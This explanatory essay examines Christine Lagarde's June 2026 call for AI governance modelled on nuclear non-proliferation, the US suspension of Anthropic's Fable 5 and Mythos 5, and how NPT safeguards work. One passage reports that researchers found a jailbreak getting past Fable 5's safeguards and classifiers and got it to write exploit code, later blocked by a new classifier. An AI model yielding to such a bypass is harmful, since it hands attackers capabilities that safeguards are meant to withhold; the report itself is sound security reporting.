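# Christine Lagarde's June 2026 call for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

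## Who was speaking in Venice, and what had just happened in AI?

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave a speech on artificial intelligence in Venice on 17 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), she warned that AI could set off financial crises and called for global governance of AI modelled on the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Such policy, usually called non-proliferation, aims to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, not to reduce what the present holders have. Central bankers rarely talk about arms control, and Lagarde's audience had come to hear about jobs. But five days earlier the United States government had cut off the world's access to two of the most capable AI models on the market, and she used this as her example of how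 exposed Europe was.

### Lagarde and the ECB

The ECB is the central bank of the euro area. Its first duty is to keep prices stable, which it defines as 2% inflation over the medium term, and its main tool is the interest rate. Six days before Lagarde spoke in Venice, the ECB raised its three key rates by a quarter of a percentage point. She attributed the increase to inflation pressure from the war in the Middle East, according to a summary of her press conference, *ECB President Christine Lagarde Speaks to Reporters Following Governing Council Meeting* (2026).

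Since 2014 the ECB has also directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. It checks that they hold enough capital and tests how they would cope with shocks, lately including cyberattacks that use AI. It also monitors financial stability, the condition in which banks, markets and payment systems keep working when something goes wrong. Central banks have long had this concern. Draghi (2019), in *Twenty Years of the ECB's monetary policy*, noted that governments often founded them after a crisis. The Federal Reserve followed a series of American banking panics, and the euro was a response to repeated exchange-rate instability. The ECB has no authority over AI companies and cannot negotiate treaties, so when its president asks for a global regime, she is trying to persuade governments.

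Lagarde is a lawyer who chaired the international law firm Baker McKenzie before she entered French politics. She was France's finance minister from 2007 to 2011, through the worst of the global financial crisis. She then ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that can no longer pay their bills, until 2019, when she succeeded Mario Draghi at the ECB. Much of her work in those twelve years was dealing with financial crises that had crossed borders.

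Lagarde came to Venice wanting Europe to use much more AI. Central Banking's *Lagarde says talk of AI bubble misses 'bigger picture'* describes her as a former sceptic. In Bratislava in November 2025, she urged EU member states to "remove all the obstacles" to adopting the technology. Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) notes that Draghi had argued along similar lines in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. Since American companies supply most of the best models, greater adoption also makes Europe more dependent on them, at least until it has comparable models of its own.

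### The symposium

Lagarde's hosts were the COTEC foundations of Italy, Spain and Portugal, which promote innovation. King Juan Carlos initiated the Spanish one in 1990, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *King Felipe VI, at the COTEC Europe Summit* (2026). Since 2005 the foundations have held joint meetings that move between the three countries and bring together their heads of state. The 19th, titled "Rethinking work in the age of AI: Transformation, Opportunity, Governance", took place at the Giorgio Cini Foundation on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore.

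The "governance" in that title had more to do with skills and jobs than with relations between states. In COTEC Europe's *Concept note*, the organisers worry about a mismatch between the skills people have and those employers will want, and about the social friction that could follow. They look to schools, universities, employers and unions for answers. The morning's speakers included executives from the energy companies Eni and Galp, a philosopher of mind, a robotics researcher, and the president and the chief compliance officer of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but nobody on the programme was a specialist in arms control.

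The organisers gave Lagarde twenty minutes, from 12.50 to 13.10. The foundations had just signed a memorandum, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Mattarella to the EU* describes as a trilateral agreement on AI. She was followed by King Felipe VI of Spain, President António José Seguro of Portugal and President Sergio Mattarella of Italy, who focused on work, regulation and Europe's dependence on others. Mattarella (2026), in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*, thanked her for lending the meeting special importance. A short keynote before a king and two presidents is better suited to introducing an idea than to working out who would inspect what, so it would be unreasonable to expect a draft treaty from it.

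### Mythos and the people who could use it

In April 2026, two months before Lagarde spoke, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a small group of organisations. Herrera and Nolan (2026) explain in *The week that changed AI* that Mythos stood out because it could find previously unknown security flaws, even in open-source code that human specialists had studied for decades. It could then combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the American government's response, largely because such attacks might damage the global financial system.

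A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to the people who repair the software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos first to 12 partners so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before hackers found them. All 12 were American technology or financial firms whose systems support critical infrastructure. About 40 more American software companies joined, in consultation with US security agencies.

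Foreign governments and businesses wanted the same head start. A bank in Frankfurt or Milan would face the same attackers as one in New York, but had to wait for a tool that some American firms were already using. In May Lagarde complained that Europe was at a disadvantage. Anthropic then drew up a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, which the US administration approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company later told officials it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Officials in Washington lost trust in Anthropic as a result, and the National Security Agency began to press for emergency export controls.

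On 9 June Anthropic released two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and also protected it with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that follow a conversation and block the model's answer when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that somebody who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The company said that no set of safeguards was likely to withstand every attempt to get round it.

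### The cut-off of 12 June

Lagarde mentioned what happened next in her speech, but the best-known English version of her words gets the length of the suspension wrong. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*, which is labelled "Translated by AI", she says that "the most advanced AI models" had been "suspended for 90 minutes" the previous weekend, and calls this a clear reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability". The models were unavailable for about eighteen days and were still switched off while she was speaking, which is much stronger evidence for her conclusion than a 90-minute outage would be. Anthropic reportedly received 90 minutes' notice. Lagarde or the Italian reporter probably spoke of a suspension *at* 90 minutes' notice, and the machine translation turned the notice into the duration.

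The trouble began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Then on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him on to Bessent. Friday went as follows, with the time in Venice in brackets:

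- At 1 pm in Washington (7 pm), the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". This comes from an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- At 5.21 pm (11.21 pm), Anthropic received a written order. The company gives the time in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
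- By about 10 pm (4 am on Saturday), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline.

The two sides disagree about how sudden this was, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both accounts. The person close to Anthropic said the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before the ultimatum. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the product, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. The figure of 90 minutes therefore comes from only one side. Either way, Anthropic received some warning, which its customers in Europe did not.

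Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the order. It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of this power on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use the two models, wherever that person was. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, but kept its other models running. Lagarde's phrase "the most advanced AI models" referred to the two that Anthropic switched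 off.

Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics. When the company later tested the jailbreak, it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it says government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

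Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already hostile. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the June order. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked for the same administration, said he could not tell whether he was seeing a legal campaign against one company or extreme hawkishness on security.

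The motive made little practical difference to Europeans. Washington had decided that a capability was too dangerous to leave American hands, and had stopped it from spreading with a licensing rule that covered allies and rivals alike. This resembled non-proliferation, except that one government imposed it overnight, while the nuclear version rests on a treaty that states chose to join. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it, and that AI had become infrastructure. In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". Lagarde made a similar complaint in Venice, saying that Europe relied on a handful of companies in a single country.

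When Lagarde spoke, nobody outside the talks knew when the models would return. Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On Wednesday 17 June, the day of the symposium, Amodei and President Trump were in the same room at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, where Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

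The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Access to Mythos 5 expanded more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to more of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

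The US government had not settled on a lasting procedure. An administration official said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its late June release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

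## What did Lagarde say about non-proliferation, and what did she leave open?

Lagarde's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons seems to be available only in paraphrase. The Next Web, which reported it, quoted five other passages of the speech but not this one, and no official text appears to be public. She may have asked governments for an AI treaty, praised the nuclear agreements as a precedent, or drawn a looser parallel. Her argument about AI and financial crises is much better documented, and it limits what she could sensibly have meant by the comparison.

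### The reports of the speech

The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore published several short items on the speech, all machine-translated into English, and none mentions nuclear weapons. One, on Europe's dependence, contains the garbled "90 minutes". Another, *ECB*, covers financial crises, and *Markets* covers share prices and debt. The Miami Herald's *Europe fires another salvo at U.S. tech companies*, a commentary from TheStreet, has a longer version of one quotation but doesn't mention nuclear weapons either.

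The quotations are similar enough to show they come from the same speech, but the wording varies. In The Next Web's version, Lagarde said, "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations." In Il Sole 24 Ore's version, Europe "cannot hold back AI", with no mention of regulations. Financial crises wipe out savings in The Next Web's version and destroy wealth in the Italian paper's. Il Sole 24 Ore also reports her complaint that the leading AI companies are all in one jurisdiction and, within it, in "a single country", which makes little sense if the jurisdiction is the United States. She probably said "state", which Italian translates with the same word it uses for a sovereign country, and meant California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

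The order of her remarks is uncertain too. The Next Web follows her line about financial crises with a sentence about how "these systems" are expanding through the economy, although she hasn't mentioned any systems yet. Il Sole 24 Ore puts almost the same thought in the passage about Europe's dependence on American AI, where it fits much better, so The Next Web probably joined two separate parts of the speech. She most likely spoke first about Europe's dependence, then about the wave of AI that Europe cannot stop and the damage that financial crises do, and finally about what Europe should do about it.

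### Her argument about AI and financial crises

Lagarde's argument seems to start from the previous weekend's cut-off. She said Europe's dependence on foreign AI was growing every day because the systems kept improving and becoming more important to the economy.

She then compared AI to a tidal wave that Europe could not stop but could prepare for, so that people would benefit from the technology and have some protection against its dangers. In the reported passages, she does not explain why nobody can stop AI and seems to have taken it as given.

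She then linked the symposium's subject, work, to her own job. Financial crises, she said, had destroyed more jobs and savings in recent history than technology ever had. If that is right, people who worry about AI and employment should worry about a crash as well as automation, and preventing a crash is a central bank's responsibility. She said that making sure AI did not cause one was "how we at the ECB can best serve the people of Europe". The comparison shows how much harm crises do, but not that AI could cause one. She gave two reasons to think it could.

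One was the stock market. Technology investment in the United States had passed the level of the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Seven companies made up almost a third of the market, and their debts were rising. When share prices and private debt rise strongly together, she said, a financial crisis follows within two years in one case in seven. She did not say that Europe or America was in that position. Growth in private debt was contained and she saw no such crisis emerging, but she said "the direction of travel requires attention". If the boom collapsed, Europeans would face more expensive loans, lower confidence, job losses and shrinking savings.

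The other was AI's use within finance. Lagarde said it would create "new concentrations of risk and new openings for those who would do harm". Risk could become concentrated if many banks relied on the same few AI suppliers, so that one failure hit them all at once. The "openings" are for attackers. The ECB had already tested 109 banks against a severe AI-powered cyberattack, and Lagarde was going to write to bank chief executives that resilience would take serious investment.

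Her broader remedies were careful oversight and a European capital markets union, a long-standing plan to let savings and investment move between EU countries as easily as within one. Bonini (2025), in *Lagarde*, reported that she renewed her call to complete the union in a November 2025 appearance in Bratislava, where she argued that AI spreads more slowly where capital markets are not integrated. With the union in place, a company in Lisbon that wants to build or adopt AI would have more investors to turn to, so one of her main proposals for preventing an AI crisis would also help AI spread faster.

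Europe could do all of this without the agreement of Washington or Beijing. In the reported parts of the speech, only AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would need rival governments to cooperate, and that proposal doesn't follow easily from the rest. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from spreading would not keep American share prices from falling or give Europe its own models. It might reduce the threat from attackers, the only danger Lagarde described that is really a problem of proliferation, by keeping the strongest hacking tools out of their hands.

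### The wording of the nuclear comparison

The Next Web words Lagarde's comparison in three slightly different ways. In the headline she calls for "Cold War-style non-proliferation governance", in the summary she wants governance "like nuclear non-proliferation treaties", and in the opening sentence she wants it "modelled on" the Cold War agreements. Governance modelled on the nuclear agreements would borrow some of their mechanisms, whereas "Cold War-style" governance might share little more than a sense of urgency. She asks for governance in all three versions but doesn't explicitly propose a treaty in any of them. The article's closing remark that the tools exist and the treaties do not is the reporter's own.

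The explanation of why nuclear agreements make a good model also comes from the reporter, who writes that they worked because they "created a shared framework between adversaries". In the next sentence, which starts with "Lagarde is arguing", the reporter writes that she wants the same level of international coordination for AI, and adds that neither the G7 nor any existing institution provides it. This interprets the speech rather than quoting it. Even the claim that the agreements kept the world safe from nuclear weapons appears in the paraphrase, so it could be her judgement or the reporter's.

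The reporter's explanation also shifts the comparison's emphasis. Non-proliferation is mainly about countries that do not have the weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. "A shared framework between adversaries" sounds more like the deals in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT would require most of the world to go without something that a few countries have, while one modelled on the American-Soviet deals would require the United States and China to restrain themselves. Most European governments would find the second kind much easier to support, even though "non-proliferation" refers to the first.

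Lagarde probably did make the comparison, though only The Next Web seems to have reported it. The outlet built its headline on it, and several of the article's other quotations closely match independent reports. Il Sole 24 Ore's items don't mention the comparison, but they are only a few sentences long and deal with other themes, so the omission is weak evidence against it. President Mattarella, who spoke after her, did not take up the comparison either. He warned of a "new international disorder" in which a very few private companies disregard every rule, and said that no country could face the challenge alone, but he called for a European response. Lagarde probably mentioned nuclear non-proliferation briefly in a twenty-minute speech mostly about other things, and the reporter chose it for the headline.

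A lecture Lagarde gave in Bologna on 5 March 2026 is a better guide to her views on cooperation, because the ECB published the text. She described governments exploiting one another's dependencies and using trade policy as a weapon. The share of trade among G20 economies affected by new tariffs and import restrictions had risen more than fourfold in a year. For these conditions she recommended "layered" cooperation, which with rivals would be limited to a "minimum viable" level on AI safety. This aim is modest, because countries that distrust each other would not have to share technology or agree about much else.

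She also gave reasons why even rivals might need to deal with one another. The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil* reports some of her figures. For each major region to build its own self-sufficient supply chain for computer chips would cost more than $1 trillion upfront and raise prices by 35% to 65%. The largest training runs, which create new models, cost nearly $1 billion each, while running a finished model is relatively cheap, so developers need big markets to earn their money back. The EU makes up a fifth of the global AI market, and the leading American technology companies earn around a quarter of their revenue in Europe.

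If the Venice comparison was shorthand for this position, Lagarde meant it loosely, to suggest that hostile powers once agreed on a few rules about nuclear weapons and might do the same for AI. But the lecture came before Anthropic released Mythos and before the June cut-off, and she may have wanted something stricter by the summer.

### Stopping the spread of something nobody can stop

The word "non-proliferation" fits poorly with Lagarde's statement, in the same speech, that Europe could not stop AI, and she did not want Europe to stop it. In her Bratislava speech, *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. She thought AI's effect on the economy as a whole was likewise still barely visible. She advised using AI throughout the economy so that Europe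 could turn its late start into an advantage.

She held to this view after Venice. In August, she warned that Europe's fragmented single market could not support its ambition to compete in AI, Euronews reported. In September, she argued that Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off, as Stan (2026) reported in *Lagarde*. That article gives the United States 75% of the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and Europe 5%. Lagarde saw this gap as leverage against Europe. A general ban on the spread of advanced AI would make the gap permanent, so she can hardly have been asking for one.

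Lagarde could have meant that governments should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities and let everything else spread. The nuclear system similarly distinguishes between power stations and bombs. This reading fits her hope that people would benefit from AI and be protected from its dangers. It also fits a warning a week earlier from Kristalina Georgieva, who runs the IMF, that AI of the Mythos class "can be used to destroy the financial system".

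A power station and a bomb are different objects, but a bank looking for flaws in its own software and a criminal looking for a way in may want the same AI model. Any restriction would therefore have to distinguish between users. Anthropic and the US government had already tried that with Mythos, and Lagarde had objected. She could only support such a system if European banks were among the approved users. The Next Web's article has the same problem. It treats Europe's struggle to get Mythos as a sign of how far away proper governance is, but non-proliferation would cause the same struggle for anyone who wasn't approved.

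The contradiction also shrinks if Lagarde was stressing the word "our". On that reading, European regulations cannot stop AI because American and Chinese companies develop most of it, but an agreement that included their governments might. This reading depends heavily on a phrase that is missing from the Italian paper's version, and it does not match what she said next. After admitting the limits of European rules, she talked about preparing for AI and did not mention negotiations to control it.

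A third possibility is that she admired the diplomacy of the nuclear agreements more than their content. In that case, the lesson for AI would be that enemies can agree on a minimum, such as a promise not to use AI against each other's banks, without having to stop its spread. Her Bologna lecture supports this reading best. But "non-proliferation" would then be the wrong word, because it means preventing spread.

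The looser, diplomatic reading is the most likely, because it agrees with what Lagarde had already written. It does not rule out restrictions on the worst capabilities, since rivals could agree on those as their minimum. The evidence does not support the idea that she wanted to copy the NPT as a whole, with a small group of recognised holders and a promise by everyone else to go without. Based on the compute figures above, Europe would have a weak claim to a place in that group.

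### What she left open

In the reported parts of the speech, Lagarde did not describe how an AI agreement would work. Anyone turning the comparison into policy would have to settle at least the following points.

- What the agreement would control. It could be the specialised chips that supply compute, or the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. It could also be a capability such as finding software flaws, or only a use, such as attacking a bank. The other answers depend on this one, because inspectors can count chips in a building but cannot count intentions.
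- Who would join. Lagarde did not name the United States or China as parties, though an agreement without either would miss most of the leading developers. Nor is it clear whether the EU would sign as a bloc, or what role there would be for the companies, which hold the technology themselves.
- What each side would give up. In the NPT, countries that went without the weapon were promised something in return. Lagarde did not say whether countries without frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, would get guaranteed access to them. After the events of the previous weekend, this may have been the term that mattered most to Europe.
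- Which body would be in charge. She proposed no new agency and gave no existing one the job.
- How anyone would check compliance. The reports contain nothing about inspections, or about whether companies would have to open their data centres or their models to foreign officials.
- What would happen to a country or company that broke the rules. She mentioned no penalties, and did not say whether the rules would be legally binding in the first place.

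## How did the Cold War system against nuclear spread work, and how well?

The governments that built the nuclear system had to address every point on that list. This took several agreements and about thirty years, and they never found a reliable answer to the last point, what happens to a country that breaks the rules. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than people feared in the 1960s, but it is harder to say how much of that is due to the system. As of 2026, parts of it have stopped working.

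### Two kinds of agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their own arsenals in 1972, when they capped missile launchers and missile defences. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and a series of treaties that began in 1991 reduced long-range arsenals. Countries such as Sweden and Brazil took no part in these agreements, which were between two roughly equal rivals that gave up similar things and could count many of each other's missiles by satellite.

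In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Governments negotiated a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

The NPT, by contrast, doesn't cap any country's arsenal, and the superpowers together had far more warheads in the mid-1980s than when they signed it. But they did write much of it together, and in 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Next Web's phrase about a shared framework between adversaries is therefore partly true of the NPT as well, although the interest the superpowers shared was in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

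### What each side promised

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the full text of the treaty's eleven articles. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India tested its first device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which any of the five can block.

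The five promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. Article III requires the other parties, but not the five, to accept safeguards. These are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material.

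In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and countries with the technology agree to help those without it. In Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article V offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals, but the idea fell out of favour and the clause no longer has any practical effect.

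Karim Haggag directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes annual estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes him on the "grand bargain". In his account, other states go without nuclear weapons if the five recognised nuclear powers move towards disarmament. The states that go without also have a bargain among themselves. Each gives up the bomb on the understanding that its neighbours will too, and inspections let it check. For a country with a nervous neighbour, this may be worth more than a distant promise of disarmament from Washington or Moscow.

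The promises are not equally enforceable. A non-nuclear-weapon state's duties apply as soon as it joins, and inspectors check them. The five nuclear-weapon states have no deadline and no inspectors, and Article VI obliges them to negotiate but does not fix a result. The other parties had some leverage at first because the treaty would run for only 25 years before a conference decided whether to extend it. They lost that leverage in 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

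Article X lets any party leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their approval.

### How the inspectors check

Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, before the NPT existed. It belongs to the UN system but runs its own affairs. Under the NPT, each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory.

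1. The state declares what material it has and where, and hands over the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building, a step that NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, calls design information verification.
2. The operator keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Opening stock plus additions, minus removals, should equal closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors find 107 kg, then 3 kg is "material unaccounted for", and they have to work out whether somebody took it or the scales were wrong.
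3. Inspectors fix seals to containers and equipment, and install cameras, so that they know what happened between visits. They call this continuity of knowledge. Once somebody breaks the seals or removes the cameras, as Georgia Tech explains, the chain is gone, along with confidence about what is going on inside.
4. Inspectors visit to count items, take measurements and collect samples for laboratories. They may also wipe surfaces for particles that would give away undeclared work.
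5. The IAEA's staff draw a conclusion about each state every year. If they find a serious problem, the agency's board of 35 countries can declare the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The Security Council is a weak point because its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, can each veto a resolution. Punishment therefore depends on whether they agree about the offender.

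In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications, checked 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities. But its inspections are most thorough in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards only on civilian facilities they volunteer. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

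The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which the making of a bomb can't be ruled out. Inspectors should worry if that much is missing. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. The 8 kg and 25 kg figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon.

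Inspectors use the significant quantity to plan their work at a facility, so that they can conclude nobody has removed that much material since the last balance. How often they visit depends on estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb components if it had everything else ready. Plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, pure oxides one to three weeks, and used reactor fuel one to three months. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power stations, would take three to twelve months.

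The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. The plutonium threshold would then be about 1 kg. Measurement error is a problem at large plants even with the existing threshold. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore don't rely on the accounts alone.

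A determined state can also deceive inspectors. The glossary lists false records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another site for an inspection. A state might also remove a little nuclear material at a time. The agency says it cannot give absolute assurance, and aims to make early detection likely enough to deter governments.

### Secret sites and risky exports

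Iraq showed that a country could pass its inspections and still have a weapons programme. It had joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, mostly in places that earlier inspectors had never visited. The earlier inspectors had mainly checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct and had no good way to find out whether the declarations were complete.

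In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to find undeclared nuclear activities, and in 1997 its members approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and related research, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can compare this information with satellite images, trade records and environmental samples. When they find no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

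The protocol is voluntary, which is its main weakness. The IAEA counted 47 countries that had not brought one into force by mid-2025, and three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to an EU statement published by the bloc's diplomatic service in June 2026, Guinea and Somalia have since adopted both a protocol and a safeguards agreement, and 75 countries have a broader conclusion. For most countries, then, the agency can say that declared material is where it should be, but is less sure that there is nothing undeclared.

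The Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to stop countries from getting the means to build a bomb. Exporting countries formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1978 they have published guidelines on what to sell and under what conditions. One list covers reactors, enrichment plants and other goods made for nuclear use, and another covers dual-use items, meaning industrial equipment, materials and software that would also help a weapons programme.

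The group is stricter than the treaty about enrichment plants and about reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. The NPT lets a country build either for peaceful purposes if it accepts safeguards. The country could then build up a stock of material and leave the treaty with three months' notice, much closer to a bomb than when it started. Under the group's criteria, which the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) reproduces, suppliers should not sell such plants to a country outside the NPT or in breach of its obligations.

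These guidelines are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus. In 2008 its members made an exception to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the NPT. The group also causes resentment among countries that expected the "fullest possible exchange" of technology promised in Article IV, because the sellers agreed among themselves what to withhold.

### The record since 1963

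On 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on testing. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he imagined a future president facing as many as 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. SIPRI estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026, and Russia and the United States hold about 83% of those available for use. The table also includes South Africa, the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

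| Country | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia | 1949, as the Soviet Union | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
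| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| South Africa | None acknowledged | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |

South Africa built six bombs in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. It dismantled them around 1990, joined the treaty and then told the world what it had done. IAEA inspectors went through the production records to check that no material was missing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. They sent the weapons to Russia by 1996 and joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states.

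North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, received help with civilian nuclear technology, and in the early 1990s gave inspectors a declaration that did not match the samples they took. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Inspectors returned for a time, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. Outsiders now have to rely on satellite pictures, airborne particles and earthquake sensors. SIPRI estimates that North Korea may have about 60 warheads, with enough material for at least 30 more.

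Safeguards inspectors warned about North Korea's nuclear programme more than a decade before its first test, but years of sanctions, talks and offers of aid did not stop it. Better measurements would have made little difference, because the great powers were unwilling to use force and China would not let its neighbour collapse.

### Was it the treaty?

The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine is weaker evidence for the NPT than it seems, though it is often cited. Kennedy was describing what might happen without a test ban, and he was trying to win support for one. The spread was also already slower than he feared before the treaty could have had much effect. He had feared ten nuclear powers by 1970, the year the treaty entered into force, but there were five, or six with Israel.

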